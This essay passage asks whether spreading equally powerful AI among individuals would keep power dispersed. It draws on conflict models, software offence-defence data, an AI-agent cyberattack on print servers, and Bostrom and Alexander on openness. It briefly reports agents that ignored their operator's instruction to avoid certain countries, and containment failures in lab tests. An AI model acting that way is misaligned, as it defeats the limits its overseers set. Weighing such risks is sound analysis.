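Even if everyone got the same link on the same day and every linked AI served its user, augmented people would have to restrain one another for power to stay dispersed. Levy raised a version of this problem with OpenAI's founders before they had said anything about implants. In the 2015 interview that Alexander quotes, he asked them, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?"

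Musk said they had debated this question quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors" than that a single AI, a billion times more powerful than anything else, would turn out well. He said nothing could counteract that one AI if it went wrong or a malicious person got control of it.

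Musk made the same point when he warned about a lone Superman, though according to Wait But Why he was discussing OpenAI's practice of publishing its research, not implants. He did tell Urban that he hoped for billions of "human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future".

Like Brockman's argument, this requires people of roughly equal strength who can act together in time. It also requires that stopping an attack be about as easy as launching one.

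### A million people against one organization

Even if everyone had the same implants, groups would still differ in power, because a company or an army can combine the strength of everyone who works for it and add machines that most people can't afford. An augmented individual may still face an opponent many times stronger.

Suppose an organization with a million units of strength tries to seize power from a million people who have one unit each. In a simple model of conflict, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight:

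chance that the people win = S^m / (S^m + T^m)

S is the strength of the people who resist, T is the organization's strength, and m sets how much being stronger matters. When m is 1, each side's success is proportional to its strength.

| Share of people who resist | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One in ten | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| One in a hundred | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

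If everyone resists the organization, the odds are even. If only one person in a hundred resists, and the chance of success is proportional to strength, the people win about 1% of the time. Making everyone ten times as capable doesn't change these odds, because the organization's members have implants too.

It is hard to get everyone to resist, even if they all hate the organization. When m is 1 and everyone else is already resisting, one more person raises the chance of winning by about one in four million. Someone who risked prison for that would have to care a great deal about other people, or about doing the right thing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share, because each member can leave the work to the others.

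Augmentation could help people resist if it linked them so that they could find one another quickly and agree on a plan. If the share who resisted then rose from one in a hundred to one in ten, their chance of winning would rise from 1% to 9%. Any increase in individual strength that everyone shared would bring a smaller gain. But people can already organize by phone, and their main difficulty is often fear of acting first.

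Resistance campaigns have succeeded more often than this model predicts. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that almost no campaign failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part at its peak, whereas under the model a group of that size has about a 3% chance of success.

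The model wrongly treats the ruler's strength as fixed, when it has always consisted largely of people who can change sides. If 35,000 people resist and half of the organization's strength defects to them, they have 535,000 units of strength against 500,000 and win slightly more often than not. Altman's faith in the good majority is therefore better founded than it appears from the table, as long as the organization still depends on people rather than robots.

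### Software flaws and the defender's advantage

Superman is a slightly misleading example, because bullets bounce off him. A planet of Supermen would be safe partly because they would all be hard to hurt. If everyone had his strength but an ordinary human body, the planet would be very dangerous.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with using it to prevent harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it as how much money each side must invest to win, relative to the other. The balance can shift even when both sides improve equally. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed.

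| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws that only the attackers find, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools help the attackers at first. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so if the tools keep improving, the defenders eventually find nearly all of them.

The Firefox browser may be an example of this. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports that its engineers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, and then an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 more, all of which they fixed in a single release. Mozilla says attackers had long had the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it. If finding flaws takes little effort, defenders can look everywhere. An elite human researcher could have found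 any of these flaws, which Mozilla takes as a sign that AI won't keep turning up entirely new kinds of flaw. But it warns that this could change if AI writes code too complicated for people to understand.

AI can also help repair software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a US defense agency's contest in which one system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%.

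But a patch protects only those who install it. In data from February 2026, Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers have become much faster. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw was about and found it before the public patch was available.

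On August 31, 2026, an attacker much like Levy's Dr. Evil used these advantages. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how a single operator, using a cheap open-weight model, directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

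Many good people had AI at least as capable as the operator's, but that didn't protect the schools, which failed to install a patch in the few days they had. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that defenders benefit from a favorable balance only if they invest in defense. An augmented school administrator might have installed the patch at once, or let the AI do it. This supports the optimists, although an AI on an ordinary server could do the same.

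Firefox's defenders also had early access to Mythos, which doesn't fit Altman's picture of many roughly equal AIs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic had offered the model only to selected partners. Mythos could also carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, cited by Poireault, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten. Defenders who get the best model first can use it for a few months before everyone else has something similar, which is long enough for an organization with the median patching time. They would lose that head start if everyone got each new model on the same day.

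This is good evidence for giving defenders early access, but it doesn't do much to support equality, because early access gives more power to the company that chooses the defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders will have the overall advantage in cybersecurity, and says this will depend partly on who has access to models, where research money goes and what standards govern deployment.

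### An engineered pathogen

Software favors defenders in the long run partly because once one person finds a flaw, everyone can copy the fix. An engineered pathogen would favor attackers, because a single release could harm everyone and each person would need separate protection. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagines a future where designing a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting the world from it is prohibitively expensive. If many independent people could make one, he expects one of them would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, as blackmail, in a war, or out of a wish to destroy the world.

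If each of 100 augmented people had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deadly catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about one in 10,000. With a million such people, it is 63%. The other 999,999 might be unable to prevent it, even if they were all good and as capable as the culprit. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter someone who expected to die too.

COVID-19 shows how slow defense can be. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within days or weeks, but Western countries did not begin vaccinating the public until December. Most of that time went into testing and manufacturing, which faster thinking would only partly speed up.

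Bostrom's case is hypothetical, and nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help. An attacker would also need materials and practical laboratory skill, which an AI can't simply provide. But developers have begun to take the danger seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Through such safeguards, an AI's maker limits what users may do with it. Supporters of merging who think each AI should do whatever its user wants would have to accept an exception for these limits, and someone would have to enforce it.

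### Alexander's criticism

In 2015, Alexander thought that Levy's question and the founders' answer missed the greater danger. He wrote that if Dr. Evil used superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that someone could control it at all.

He compared OpenAI to hypothetical people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize uranium. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts, and send instructions to every household. No country can then monopolize the bomb, but a mistake in building it destroys half the world, and somebody makes one within a week.

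He argued partly that progress might be very fast. If an AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in a month, people would have no time to balance their AIs against one another. He granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and many AIs stayed roughly equal. Events so far have been closer to this slower scenario. Several companies have traded the lead for years, and open models have stayed within months of them. But AI is improving faster than it was, so the slow years don't rule out a sudden jump later.

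Alexander also argued that people might be unable to control a powerful AI well enough to use it for anything. That claim looks too strong for the AIs of 2026, which more than a billion people use. But the agents that attacked the print servers ignored their operator's instruction to avoid 28 countries, and Poireault reports that the Moody's study also documented containment failures during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dr. Evil can use today's AI, but neither he nor the people who are supposed to stop him can rely on it to stay within the limits they set.

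His best-known argument was that openness would let the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development. A cautious "Dr. Good" might publish her discoveries and then spend years testing before she built anything, but "Dr. Amoral" could download them and build at once. (Sutskever accepted much of this in his email to Musk soon afterwards.) The argument has predicted misuse well, since the print-server attack needed only one reckless person with a downloaded model. It has been less accurate about who would build the strongest AI, because that takes so much compute that a few rich companies have set the pace, and they keep their best models closed.

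The first of these matters more for merging. If everyone has a powerful AI, the least careful user determines how much risk the others bear, no matter who trained the model.

### Bostrom on openness and many AIs

Bostrom's analysis is more favorable to OpenAI than Alexander's. He separates the control problem from what he calls the political problem of getting people with powerful AI to use it for the common good. He agrees that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the future. But it would do this by making the race closer, which makes the control problem harder.

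If a developer needed six months to make an AI safe after everything else was ready, it could take that time without being overtaken only if its rivals were more than six months behind. Only a developer with a large lead could use a safety method that made its AI run a hundred times slower. If many competitors were at about the same level, at least one would probably go ahead without such precautions.

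Events have strengthened the argument that competitors in a close race find it hard to slow down. The leading AI companies now say they may need to slow down together, because none of them wants to do it alone. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic became close competitors while keeping their best models secret, so a close race doesn't require openness. Augmenting everyone equally would also create a close race, in which a person who paused to check their AI's work would fall behind a neighbor who didn't.

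Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would contain one another. He points out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human species they once lived alongside. AIs built from the same code might share the same flaw, and then a million of them would be no safer than one. He thinks openness makes a shared flaw more likely because developers would copy one another's designs. In 2026 hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so the danger no longer depends on open code. If all the linked AIs in a city failed in the same way at once, none of them could help.

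Different AIs can also cause trouble by interacting. Bostrom cites the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs much simpler than today's AIs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

His own conclusion is tentative. He favors openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but thinks openness about code and science probably increases the risk of catastrophe once AI is very advanced. He would like some institution to be able to coordinate the whole world, which he thinks may be easier if fewer people have advanced AI to begin with. Anyone who distrusts such an institution will find it as worrying as the problem it is meant to solve. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) noted that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

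### Why dispersed power might still be safer

Rulers have usually behaved better when nobles, churches, cities, courts or voters could refuse them money and men. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Crowds gathered outside while legislators climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours 190 of them had voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way before dawn. He couldn't continue without the cooperation of many people who were free to refuse, though none of them could have stopped him alone.

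Altman was also right that a single controller is a single point of failure. If one organization held all the advanced AI, a coup inside it, a theft or an undetected flaw could affect everybody, and no outsider would be strong enough to correct it. Even a benevolent controller would eventually have a successor, who might be worse. Many independent centers make more small disasters likely, but most disasters leave someone able to respond. The print-server attack hurt 395 organizations, and the rest of the world could study it and patch their systems. This argument is strong for harms that people can survive and learn from, but it fails for a harm that reaches everyone before anybody can react, such as the pathogen in Bostrom's example.

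Buterin's program of defensive technology could make most harms survivable. His favorite precedent is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and, he thinks, helped it stay free and decentralized. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software with fewer flaws might give everyone similar protection. If these measures came first, spreading powerful AI would be much less dangerous, and his hope of keeping people involved through merging would be easier to defend. That order is hard to guarantee, because AI that helps design vaccines may be just as useful for designing diseases.

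### Individuals, firms and states

Most of the evidence that rivals restrain one another comes from organizations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic limit one another's prices because customers can switch. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for four decades, though sometimes narrowly, because each could destroy the other. Both cases involve a handful of powerful organizations that could watch one another closely, so they provide little evidence about how a million equally powerful individuals would behave.

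This kind of balance can also leave ordinary people unprotected. Three AI companies that can't dominate one another might all monitor their users. Bostrom compares a world of competing AIs to 17th-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to be on the winning side. Some of those principalities survived for a long time, but they had to choose their protectors well.

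The evidence suggests that individuals are less able to prevent attacks than to resist tyranny. One person with a cheap model could break into hundreds of organizations, undeterred by the millions of others who also had AI. Ordinary people have done much better against rulers, but mostly through parliaments, unions, courts and mass movements. In the contest above, the million people have even odds only if they act as one, which would require an organization of their own with somebody in charge.
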